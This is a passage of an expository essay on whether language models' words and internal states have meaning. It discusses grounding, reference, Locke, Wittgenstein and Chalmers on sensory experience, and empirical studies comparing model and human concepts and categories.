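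The paper argues more convincingly that a language model does not gain meaning just by being connected to a robot body. SayCan, a system from 2022, used a language model to break down a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The 2023 version of the paper points out that the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model. The model's states would have been the same if the robot had failed every time, so the robot's body could not have given them a new function.

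The same version contrasts SayCan with an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a simulated room in 2020. When the agent looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The objects then changed places, and the agent got a reward for following an instruction like "pick up a dax". Success depended on finding the right object, so Mollo and Millière had little doubt that the agent's states referred to objects in its simulated world.

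Robots now learn in this way too. In a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which engineers train on images, language, the positions of the robot's body and records of its actions. Training selects at least some of these models' states because they help choose successful actions. Mollo and Millière also ask what bears content when a language model works with a memory, a web search and other tools. It could be the language model, another part or the whole system over time. Different parts may need different accounts because they have different histories.

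### Whether the connection belongs to the model

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that theories about frogs do not carry over to language models. A frog whose detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so selection acts on how the frog itself deals with flies. He holds that a language model's training selects only for adequate language, and that any connection the model has with the world is derived from that of the people who rate its answers.

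Cojocariu thinks grounding begins before language. A cat that follows a mouse is already connected to it, and a child has met cats before learning the word "cat". The child only has to coordinate the word with that experience. A language model has learned how people use the word but has nothing to coordinate it with. He concludes that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language.

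The claim about adequate language is too strong. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false but good English, and judges who reject it are using a standard that goes beyond language. Cojocariu is right that the model borrows this standard from the judges, but Kripke and Putnam held that people also borrow reference. Cojocariu would have to show that a speaker can borrow the reference of only some words and must have learned others from experience, which is close to Harnad's view.

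Cojocariu also objects that any theory of reference only produces more descriptions, and that a description of grounding is not grounding. This is true, but it does not count against the theory. A description of digestion does not have to digest anything to be correct about which animals digest their food.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers can test a claim about what a model represents once they specify which internal state carries the information and what that state does. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to choose "are" rather than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. The hypothesis is that some state in the model represents the subject as plural.

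Researchers test whether the information is there by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and learns to classify the subject as singular or plural. They then test the probe on new sentences. If it does well, the activity carries the information, but the model may not use it. To check whether it does, researchers alter the activity, for example by erasing the information about grammatical number and leaving the rest unchanged. In one experiment, this made the model worse at choosing the right verb form, which suggests it had relied on that information.

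Researchers can combine the two methods to test whether a model has misrepresented something. Suppose the model wrongly chooses a plural verb for a singular subject. If the probe also decodes "plural" from the model's activity, researchers can shift that activity towards "singular". If the model then chooses the right verb, its original mistake probably came from a state that wrongly indicated a plural subject.

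Probes can mislead when used alone. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) examined probes trained to detect whether a statement was true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had apparently learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples, such as whether a sentence was simple and affirmative.

The best-known use of these methods is on Othello-GPT, the 2023 network that learned only from lists of moves. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The network's activity encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. Suppose four squares in a row are mine, yours, yours and empty. I can play on the empty square and trap two discs. If the first square becomes "yours", the move no longer traps anything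 in that row. This is why flipping one disc in the network's activity, as in the experiment described earlier, should change the moves it predicts.

The 2024 finding that the network relies on many partial and sometimes conflicting rules counts against the claim that it has a coherent model of the game. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that it plans ahead by trying out sequences of moves on its internal board. But none of this counts much against the claim that its states refer to squares and discs. People also refer to things when their beliefs about them are incomplete and inconsistent, as in the Columbus example.

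It is still unclear whether the states are about a board at all. They could also be described as tracking a complicated fact about the list of moves, since the list determines the position. Probes and interventions would give the same results either way. Mollo and Millière would appeal to what training selected the states for, but training rewarded correct predictions of the next move in the list, which also fits both descriptions.

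### The same reference with different conceptions

If meaning is reference, two people can mean the same thing by a word while having very different ideas of it. A botanist may know elms by their leaves, seeds and diseases, while Putnam knew only that they were trees. If the botanist says there is an elm in the park and Putnam denies it, they contradict each other. A blind person and a sighted person can likewise disagree about whether a cable is red. If a language model's words refer as people's words do, it can contradict its readers about tigers, and they can learn facts about uranium from it.

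Shared reference is not always enough for people to work together. If the botanist asks Putnam to prune the elm, he won't know which tree to prune. Shared reference also doesn't prevent misunderstandings like the one about the evening star and the morning star.

A word produced by a machine may refer to one thing and the internal state that produced it to another. In their blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have partly or entirely "alien" contents, which do not match human concepts. Training might select states that track features of the world useful for prediction or reward, even if people have no word for them.

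Suppose a model has a single state for elms and for beeches with a certain leaf shape, and this state leads it to call a beech an elm. The sentence is false because the history of the word "elm" leads back to elms. But if training selected the state for tracking both kinds of tree, the state has done what it was selected to do. The user now has a false belief about the tree, and correcting the model's facts about elms might not help, because the error came from a difference between the model's category and the user's.

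## The view that meaning rests on experience, and whether words can pass it on

A blind engineer's word "red" can refer to red because the engineer learned it from people who use it that way. Many people would still say the engineer doesn't fully know what red is. On the fourth view, the engineer lacks part of the meaning of "red", or at least part of understanding it, and can get it only by seeing something red.

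### Locke on words and ideas

The philosopher John Locke gave this view its classic form in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1689). He argued that words stand for ideas in the speaker's mind, and he counted sensations among ideas. A child who has noticed only the bright yellow of gold uses "gold" for that colour, and so calls the yellow in a peacock's tail gold as well. Other people have also noticed that gold is heavy, that it melts or that one can hammer it into shape. They all use the same word, but each can use it only for their own idea. Locke thought a word was a sign of nothing if the speaker had no idea to go with it, as when a parrot says it.

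Kripke and Putnam would say that the child is wrong about the peacock's tail, because "gold" refers to a metal. Locke could say only that the child uses the word differently from other people.

Locke held that a hearer understands a word by having the right idea, so he asked which ideas a speaker can give to someone who lacks them. Complex ideas are made up of simpler ones, and a speaker can list the parts. Someone who knows all the colours but has never seen a rainbow can learn what one is from a description of its shape, size, position and order of colours. But the idea of redness has no parts to list. Locke challenged anyone to convey the taste of a pineapple in words. A speaker can name familiar tastes it resembles, but this only reminds the hearer of those tastes.

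Locke also told of a blind man who had studied what his books and friends told him about colours, and who announced that he now understood "scarlet" and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought a blind person can learn from words what a statue is, because touch has already supplied ideas of shape, but not what a picture is. Harnad's definition of "zebra" likewise works only for someone who already has the concepts it combines.

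### Two people with exchanged colours

Locke's account makes it hard to know whether two people mean the same thing. Earlier in the *Essay*, he imagined that a violet gives one person the experience that a marigold gives another, and the other way round. Both people learned "blue" from things like violets and "yellow" from things like marigolds, so they give every flower the same name. If one says that blue is the colour of a clear sky, the other agrees, because their experiences of the sky differ in the same way. Any other description would also use words that both learned from the same objects. Locke thought that nobody could discover the difference, because one person's mind cannot enter another's body.

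Locke did not think this would matter. Both people could sort flowers and follow each other's distinctions, and he believed that people's experiences of colour are mostly alike. But the case is a problem for his own theory, because he also wrote that speakers are intelligible only if their words produce the same ideas in the hearer. By that standard, the two people misunderstand each other whenever they discuss violets, even though this never affects anything they say or do. It seems more natural to conclude that understanding requires less than having the same experience.

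According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, human colours are not symmetrical enough for a complete swap of colour experiences to go undetected in careful testing, so some philosophers imagine the swap in people who see only shades of grey. Smaller differences between people do exist. In 1968, Hurvich and colleagues tested which light looked pure green, neither bluish nor yellowish, to each of 50 people, and the answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. Light 15 nanometres from someone's pure green looks clearly bluish or yellowish to that person. Two drivers may therefore have slightly different experiences of the same traffic light, although both call it green and it would take a laboratory test to find the difference.

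### Modern forms of the view

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed in 1999 that concepts reuse the brain states involved in perceiving and acting. On this theory, often called grounded cognition, someone thinking about a strawberry partly re-creates the states they were in when they saw, tasted or picked one. The alternative is that people think with amodal representations, which don't belong to any one sense. Barsalou's theory is most plausible for concepts like red and loud, and least plausible for concepts like two. He and the philosopher Jesse Prinz extended it to mathematics and other abstract subjects, but Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reports that few researchers have followed them. Most now think people use both kinds of representation, and the evidence on mathematics favours the amodal kind.

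Lake and Murphy applied a similar requirement to computers in *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020). Chalmers quotes their claim that word meaning "in both human and AI systems must be grounded in perception and action". Barsalou is less strict and allows that an AI system might have amodal concepts. Lake and Murphy's requirement excludes a model trained only on text, but may not exclude a robot that learns from camera images and its own movements. Neither theory obviously requires conscious experience, because perception can be unconscious.

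In a 1982 story by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that no amount of physical information includes everything about conscious experience. Locke had made a related point about light. He wrote that fully understanding that light consists of little globules striking the eye would not give a blind person the idea of light, just as a description of a moving blade does not give anyone the idea of pain.

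Many philosophers think Mary gains a new concept of something she already knew about, rather than learning a new fact. Like the Babylonians with Venus, she then has two concepts of one thing. She could already think about the experience of red in terms of brain states, and now she can also think about it by remembering it. Philosophers call this second kind of concept a phenomenal concept, and most hold that a person can acquire it only by having the experience. Others think Mary gains only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red.

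Mary's position resembles that of a text-trained model, but she has seen objects, shadows and shades of grey all her life. Even if she lacks only one concept, a system with no experience at all may lack some or all of the concepts she has.

### The private language argument

Locke took for granted that a speaker can attach a word to a private idea and later use it for the same idea again. Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know about, so that nobody else could understand it. A diary in code would not be an example, because someone could break the code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, he concluded that such a language is impossible because even the speaker could not give its signs a meaning.

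Scholars disagree about nearly every detail of the argument, and some doubt that it is a single argument. On a common reading, and combined with a later passage about beetles, it goes roughly like this:

1. A diarist writes "S" whenever a certain sensation occurs. Only the diarist can observe the sensation, and nothing else gives "S" a meaning.
2. A sign has a meaning only if using it correctly differs from merely seeming to oneself to use it correctly.
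3. When the diarist writes "S" again, nothing shows that this is the same sensation except that it seems the same to the diarist.
4. Whatever seems correct to the diarist therefore counts as correct, and the difference required by step 2 disappears.
5. So "S" has no meaning, even for the diarist.
6. Words like "pain" and "red" do have meanings, since people teach them to children and correct one another's mistakes.
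7. People could teach and correct these words in the same way whatever their private sensations were like.
8. So a private sensation cannot be what a public word means.

Wittgenstein's beetle example supports step 7. In section 293 of *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagined that everyone has a box, that they call whatever is in it a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. Each box might contain something different, the contents might keep changing, and some boxes might be empty. If the word "beetle" still had a use among these people, it could not be the name of whatever was in the box. Locke's two people are like two owners with different things in their boxes.

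Step 3 is the most disputed. Some critics reply that the diarist can remember the earlier sensation. They add that if memory were not good enough for this, it would not be good enough for public words either, because someone who checks a colour chart has to remember how to use it. But several people can compare their memories of "red" with one another and with the chart, while the diarist can compare a memory of the sensation only with other memories. Wittgenstein's defenders therefore say the problem is that nothing in the diarist's case would make a memory wrong, not that memory is unreliable. Critics can answer that the memory would be wrong if the two sensations were different, even if nobody could find out. Much of the argument thus depends on whether there can be a fact about this that nobody could check.

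Wittgenstein accepted that people talk about their sensations. In a passage quoted in Hauptli's lecture supplement on the *Philosophical Investigations*, he says that a language is not private if its words for sensations are tied to natural expressions of sensation. When a child falls over and cries, for example, an adult can teach the child to say "It hurts". Wittgenstein also imagined that the diarist's blood pressure rises whenever the diarist writes "S". The sign then has a use that other people can check, but it no longer matters whether the diarist identified the sensation correctly.

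It is less clear whether Wittgenstein left room for private sensations that play no part in meaning. Jaakko and Merrill Hintikka thought he did, but the paper *Philosophical Investigations 293* argues that the beetle passage is incompatible with their reading.

### Experience without private meanings

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a private experience is not the meaning of a public word. The experience might still help someone understand the word. Suppose one person multiplies by picturing beads on an abacus and another by reciting times tables. "Seven times eight" means the same to both, but the first person might not be able to work out the answer without the picture. Similarly, a sighted person may rely on experiences of red to pick out a red cable or to imagine how a red door would look.

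Step 7 is also less convincing for experiences in general than for Locke's example, where he stipulated that the exchange doesn't affect what people do. Pain makes people cry and pull their hands away. A sudden change in how colours look to someone would also affect what they do. Wittgenstein described a man who says that he sees everything red as blue today and vice versa, and who remarks on how cold the glowing coal looks. Wittgenstein thought we should be inclined to believe him.

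The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker used this example to argue that Locke's undetectable exchange is possible after all. Suppose the man learns to call the coal "red" again and later forgets how it used to look, so that he behaves as if nothing had happened. If this is possible, Shoemaker argued, someone could also have been born with colours exchanged. Daniel Dennett and others have questioned the stage where the man forgets. Once he has forgotten the change, everything seems normal to him, so perhaps his old experiences have returned. He can no longer tell us whether they have, so the story persuades only people who already think there is a fact about this.

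Block used another thought experiment to separate a word's reference from the experience that goes with it. He imagined a planet where everything has the opposite colour to its counterpart on Earth, and where people use "red" for green. A traveller arrives wearing lenses that reverse colours. The fire hydrants are green, but they look red through the lenses, and the locals call them "red", so the traveller notices nothing unusual. Block thinks that after fifty years there, the traveller's word "red" would mean green, as it does for the locals, although the hydrants would still look the same to the traveller. If he is right, the community and the surroundings can change what a word refers to while the experience stays the same.

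Block and Wittgenstein disagree about private experience, but both give reasons to reject Locke's claim that a word means the speaker's own idea. Their reasons don't rule out the weaker claim that someone who has seen red understands "red" better than someone who hasn't. Defenders of this weaker claim need to explain what the better understanding is and how much of it a speaker can pass on to someone else.

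### Instructions for the imagination

Locke expected successful speech to give the hearer the speaker's idea, but the linguist Daniel Dor expects less. In *The Instruction of Imagination* (2015), he argues that people's experiences always differ, and that a speaker uses words to tell a hearer how to imagine something. Pointing can draw attention to a snake only while both people can see it, but the sentence "There was a green snake under the bath" can still inform someone an hour later. The hearer combines memories of snakes, baths and green things into a scene. It will not match what the speaker saw, but it may be close enough to make the hearer check for a snake before getting in.

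Such instructions work only if people use each word for roughly corresponding experiences. Dor thinks they achieve this by continually checking each other's usage. When a child points at a snake and names it, the parents look at the same thing and accept the name or correct it. Many such exchanges produce a shared web of words, which is simpler and more regular than anyone's experience and leaves some parts of experience out.

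Dor's theory handles exchanged colours better than Locke's does. If one of Locke's two people tells the other about a blue flower, the flower the hearer imagines may not look the way it did to the speaker. But the instruction succeeds, because it will lead the hearer to the right flower. The theory also suggests a more hopeful view of describing pineapple to someone who has never tasted it. Someone who knows sweet and sour fruit can use those memories to imagine the taste, and may recognise a pineapple on first tasting it. Locke admitted that comparisons bring a hearer closer to the taste, but insisted that they don't supply it. He and Dor can agree on what happens in the hearer's mind and still disagree about whether it is enough for communication.

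The theory works less well for sentences like "The contract is void." A hearer can draw the right conclusions and stop making payments without seeming to imagine anything. Dor could say that the hearer imagines something very schematic, but then imagining is hard to tell from inferring.

### Thought without senses

If all thinking depended on having sensed something, a machine without senses could not understand even arithmetic. Chalmers sets out an argument against language models with two premises: they lack senses, and genuine thought requires senses. The first premise depends on what counts as a sense. Text is an input from outside, which might be enough, but it may not come with anything like the experience of seeing. Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise, by describing a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images.

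Chalmers's historical example is Avicenna's floating man, from the eleventh century. The man comes into existence fully grown, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed. Because the man has senses and merely isn't using them, Chalmers goes further and imagines a computer with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

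Such a machine seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, and he finds no good reason here. Barsalou's theory would be a reason if it applied to every concept in every possible being, but the evidence for it concerns people and is weak for mathematics. Putnam's arguments suggest that having the concept of water takes some contact with the environment, but they don't suggest this about the concept of two.

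However, conceivability is an unreliable guide to what is possible. One can imagine without contradiction that gold does not have the atomic number 79, although most philosophers think this is impossible. Researchers might discover that thought, like gold, has a hidden nature, one that involves sensing. Chalmers accepts this possibility, but replies that a machine which met every other condition for thinking would still be on a par with a thinker. He also thinks that a person born without any senses would very probably never learn to think. The example can therefore show at most that senses are not strictly necessary, and it gives little idea of how a mind could develop without them.

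Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have thoughts about numbers, logic, causes and itself. It could also suppose that three unknown quantities in the outside world obey a certain law. But it could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and it probably could not think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. If it could also read and write, sentences about Obama would connect it to him through the chains of use that Kripke described. Its grasp of "red" would still be like Mary's in her room, partly borrowed from other speakers and partly based on how colours relate to one another. Chalmers does not claim that language models are thinkers of this kind.

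Chalmers is unsure what a camera would add. A multimodal model receives a picture as a sequence of numbers, and someone could write out the same picture as text for a text-only model. If a powerful model processed both in much the same way, it would be odd if only one of them gave it a sensory concept. Neither may do so, both may, or pictures may play a special role in a multimodal model. Chalmers leans towards the view that both do, so a text-only model could have something like a sense when it processes such a translation. He also doubts that sensory concepts would help an ideal reasoner answer more questions. When Mary leaves her room, an ordinary Mary might find some questions about colour easier, but an ideal Mary could already have worked out the answers. If so, having seen red could change someone's understanding in a way that no written test would reveal.

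### Three cases

None of these thinkers discussed a blind speaker, a text-trained model and a model with cameras together, so most of the entries below are inferences from their views. The entries concern the word "red" and assume that the model with cameras has no conscious experience.

| Position | Blind speaker | Text-trained model | Model with cameras but no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Lacks the idea, so cannot know what "red" means | Has no ideas, so means nothing by any word | Also means nothing by any word |
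| Barsalou | Lacks the visual part of the concept | May have an amodal concept | Has a more human-like concept if it reuses its visual states in thinking |
| Lake and Murphy | Lacks one connection to perception but has many for other words | Lacks the grounding that word meaning needs | Meets part of the requirement, and more if it can also act |
| Phenomenal concepts | Can know the facts about red but lacks the concept that comes from seeing it | Lacks this concept, whatever others it has | Also lacks this concept |
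| Wittgenstein | Uses the public word, though not for judging colours by eye | Depends on whether producing text is enough to take part in the practice | Can take part in more of the practice, such as sorting by colour |
| Dor | Builds an imagined scene from the other senses | Has no experiences to build from | Also has none, unless stored images count |
| Chalmers | Has a partial grasp | Has a partial grasp if it can think | Probably still has only a partial grasp |

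Most of these positions predict similar behaviour from a blind speaker but describe it differently. Locke is the exception, because his trumpet story suggests that a blind person will learn almost nothing from colour words. Blind people who know that red is closer to orange than to green have learned more than that. Locke could reply that they have learned an order among colours without having an idea of any of them.

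For the model with cameras, the predictions depend partly on things engineers can test. They could alter the states that respond to red objects and see whether the model's answers about strawberries change, which would help show whether it reuses those states, as Barsalou's theory requires. They could also ask it to hand over the red cable. If it did so reliably, it would meet part of Lake and Murphy's requirement and do one of the things people do with the word "red". Neither test would show whether red looks like anything to the model, which is what Locke and the defenders of phenomenal concepts would want to know.

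## Do machine categories match human usage?

A robot that reliably hands over the red cable sorts cables by colour as people do. Researchers can test for a more general match by comparing how machines and people categorise hundreds or thousands of everyday items. Besides sorting items into categories, people judge robins to be better examples of birds than penguins, find cats more like dogs than like horses, and expect a newly discovered bird to lay eggs. A machine may match people in some of these respects but not others, so whether its categories match human usage depends on what researchers measure.

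### Measures of agreement

Representational similarity analysis, which grew out of comparisons like Laakso and Cottrell's, needs only each system's distances between the same items. Robin, sparrow, penguin and bat form six pairs. Suppose people and a model rank these pairs as follows, with 1 for the closest pair:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| robin–sparrow | 1 | 1 |
| robin–penguin | 2 | 2 |
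| sparrow–penguin | 3 | 4 |
| sparrow–bat | 4 | 3 |
| robin–bat | 5 | 5 |
| penguin–bat | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Two pairs differ by one rank each, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

People rank every pair of birds as closer than any pair of a bird and a bat, but the model places the sparrow closer to the bat than to the penguin, despite the almost perfect correlation. Swapping ranks 5 and 6 instead would also have given a correlation of 0.94, but would have kept the birds closer to one another than to the bat.

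A high correlation can hide even more when the items come from very different categories. A set of 100 items in ten categories of ten has 4,950 pairs, and 450 of them are within a category. Suppose a model ranks every within-category pair as closer than any other pair and orders the other pairs exactly as people do, but orders the 450 within-category pairs at random. Its distances would contain no information about whether a robin is more like a sparrow or a penguin, yet the correlation would still be above 0.999 on average.

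To test category boundaries, researchers can let a program group a model's embeddings and compare the groups with people's categories. Mutual information measures how much an item's group tells us about its category. Suppose people sort robin, sparrow, car and truck into birds and vehicles. If the program makes the same two groups, the group gives away the category, which is worth 1 bit. If it puts the robin with the car and the sparrow with the truck, the group tells us nothing. Random groups usually share some information with the categories by luck, so researchers correct for this:

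adjusted mutual information = (information shared − amount expected by chance) / (most possible − amount expected by chance)

The result is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

Another common test is the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object provides a context for comparing the other two. People may pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. The similarity of two objects is the proportion of contexts in which people pair them.

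### Category boundaries and typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of category boundaries and typicality between people and models. Shani and colleagues digitised three classic studies from the 1970s, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, in which people judged how well items fitted their categories. They then compared the combined set of 1,049 items in 34 categories with the embeddings of more than 40 models. The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

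The standard k-means algorithm divided each model's embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories, keeping the items in each group as close together as it could. Every model's groups matched the human categories better than chance would predict. Adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged about 0.45 for the initial word vectors, before context had changed them, and about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, has 340 million parameters and scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger. Even word2vec came close to the current models, as one would expect if counts of which words occur together are enough to separate birds from furniture.

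The models did much worse on typicality. For each item, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between its vector and the vector of its category's name, for example between "robin" and "bird". The Spearman correlation between these cosines and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that predict the next token. The initial word vectors reflected typicality better than the layers that best separated the categories.

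Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. They give each way of grouping N items a score, where lower is better:

L = [log₂ N − (1/N) × sum over groups of n log₂ n] + average squared distance of items from the centre of their group

Here n is the number of items in a group, and the bracket measures how many bits it takes to specify which group an item belongs to. Suppose a model's embeddings have one dimension, with the robin at 1, the sparrow at 2, the bat at 3 and the penguin at 9. People put the three birds together and the bat on its own. The birds' centre is at 4, so the average squared distance from an item to its group's centre is (9 + 4 + 25 + 0)/4 = 9.5. The k-means program would put the penguin on its own, which reduces the average to 0.5. The bracket is 0.81 in both cases, because both groupings have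 one group of three and one of one. Adding the two terms gives a score of 10.3 for people's grouping and 1.3 for the program's.

In the real data too, every model's groups scored better than people's categories. But k-means forms groups to keep distances small, and distance is one of the two terms in the score. People's categories did not come from these embeddings, so they would almost always score worse, whatever people's concepts were like. The scores therefore do not show that human concepts are richer, but the results on boundaries and typicality do not depend on these scores.

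To see when categories appear during training, Shani and colleagues examined 57 saved versions of OLMo-7B, an open language model, from step 1,000 to step 557,000. Agreement with human categories rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps. From then until step 500,000, agreement improved only slowly, but the layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd. The model learned to separate everyday categories early and kept reorganising how it did so. Because the score combines all the categories, it does not show whether broad distinctions came first, as Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts for much simpler networks.

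### Is the distance between vectors a fair test?

If the cosine distance between word vectors correlates only weakly with typicality, the model may lack information about typicality, or it may have information that the cosine does not measure. The model uses a word's vector for everything it does with the word, including grammar and style, and all of this affects the cosine. And if typicality is similarity to a prototype, the vector for the word "bird" may not lie where the prototype of a bird would.

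Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, show how much the choice of measure matters. They collected 400 sentences about a concept such as "cat" and 1,000 about other things, then looked for units in the network whose activity distinguished the two sets. They measured the similarity of two concepts by dividing the number of units that responded to both by the number that responded to either. If "cat" and "dog" each had 80 units and shared 60 of them, their similarity would be 60/100, or 0.6.

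In a model with 12 billion parameters, this overlap correlated at 0.79 with people's similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. The best result for cosines was 0.25, and the correlation between people was 0.84. The units also reflected a hierarchy. Of those that responded to all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42 percent also responded to "animal", far more than in control comparisons.

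Some of this advantage may come from the sentences used in the unit measure. It drew on hundreds of sentences about each concept, while the cosine compared single words, and sentences about cats and dogs probably share much of their vocabulary. Fedzechkina and colleagues also tested similarity, not typicality. Still, their result makes it risky to conclude from a low cosine that a model lacks human-like internal structure.

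Researchers can also measure similarity by asking a model to pick the odd one out, instead of comparing its vectors. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used both methods on the same models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. For Qwen2-VL, which accepts images, similarities based on its odd-one-out answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.42 for cosines between its vectors. For Llama 3.1, which accepts only text, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49.

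How closely a model appears to match people depends on how it is questioned, however. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared several ways of eliciting similarities from people and from an earlier language model. When the model listed the features of each item, the similarities derived from its lists accounted for 89 percent of the variation in distances based on people's feature lists. When the model rated the similarity of pairs directly, its ratings accounted for only 32 percent. Someone who used only one of these methods could have concluded that the model's concepts were very human-like or hardly human-like at all, depending on the method.

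### Closer agreement when models answer questions

A description such as "Earth's natural satellite" avoids some of the problems with single words because it is less ambiguous. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models example descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description with its word missing. LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only on text, produced exactly the intended word 80 percent of the time after one example and 89 percent after 24.

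To test whether the model was just copying, researchers included an example that paired the new description with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly produced the right word, even though the misleading example was still there.

Xu and colleagues then used the model's internal state after each description as the embedding of the concept. Similarities between these embeddings correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. The embeddings also predicted 52 percent of people's choices in the odd-one-out task, where guessing would get 33 percent right. Because people often disagree on this task, Du and colleagues put the limit for any method at about 67 percent, so the model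 got a little over halfway from guessing to the best possible result. People chose between photographs, whereas the model had only descriptions, so part of the gap may be due to details that the descriptions left out.

Xu and colleagues' results still come from inside the model, but they depend on first giving it a suitable task. This suggests that single word vectors gave weak results partly because they lacked context.

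For their main experiment, Du and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to two models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini photographs. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so the researchers collected answers for 4.7 million of them from each model, as others had done with people. They then assigned each object 66 non-negative numbers and adjusted them to predict the answers as well as possible. Each number shows how strongly an object has some property that affects the choices.

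Du and colleagues used these numbers to assign each object to whichever of 18 categories had the closest average. This gave the right category for 83 percent of objects with GPT-3.5's numbers, 78 percent with Gemini's and 87 percent with people's. Many of the properties were easy to interpret, and people and models shared several, such as being an animal, food or a piece of technology. Some appeared only in people's choices, including red, white, black, tubular and spherical. Others appeared only in the models' choices, such as being a vegetable, headwear or livestock. Du and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean people fail to notice that something is a vegetable. People may treat vegetables as part of a broader property, food.

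In 2026, Hong, Shao and Feng, in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, asked for ratings instead. They took 766 verbs and nouns from stories told in Mandarin. Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated each word on ten scales:

- perception, movement, space and time
- socialness, animacy and emotion
- attention, causality and drive

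Larger models agreed with people more. The largest differences were on animacy, emotion and socialness.

Hong and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of someone telling the stories and of 22 listeners. The listeners' brain activity partly followed the speaker's, and both people's and models' ratings of the words helped predict this relationship beyond what the sounds alone predicted. This suggests that the models' ratings captured something about how people understand stories. However, the two sets of ratings predicted brain activity about equally well even though they differed in content. The social and emotional differences are surprising if one expects text-trained models to have trouble mainly with how things look and feel. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found the gap there in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

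### Naming a member of a category

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the items. When people have to think of a tree themselves, their answers give different information about how they use the category. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree". Each model answered most requests eight times.

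The answers were very similar. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named, hammer 95 percent of the tools, and rose 92 percent of the flowers. When asked just to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. Even models that did not give the most common answer tended to give the same alternative. For condiments, 91 percent of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

Parikh compared the models with surveys in which American undergraduates listed as many members of a category as they could. He counted only each person's first answer. The full distribution of people's answers was available for 14 categories. To make the comparison fairer, he gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer.

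| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of different answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The effective number is the number of equally popular answers that would produce the same spread. It would be 4 if a group split evenly among oak, maple, pine and elm. The most common answer was the same for models and people in only 5 of the 14 categories. Still, 92 percent of the models' answers matched one that at least one person had given. The models stayed mostly within human usage but covered a small part of it. For example, 14 percent of people named orange as their first fruit, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The models' answers varied more than people's in one category, countries. Two thirds of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others.

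Oak, hammer and rose are all very typical examples. Models that predict the next token thus almost always name typical members of a category when asked, even though their word vectors hardly reflected typicality in Shani and colleagues' test. This is further evidence that the cosine misses some of what the models have learned about typicality. The models aren't simply choosing common words, since the most popular answer was also the one that appears most often in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories.

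Open models with saved training stages show when the narrowing happens. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the models' favourite rose from 23 to 54 percent during training on sample requests with good replies, and changed little in later stages. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer requests at all. The model had already ranked these favourites highly before this training, so pretraining seems to supply the preference, and further training makes the model act on it more consistently.

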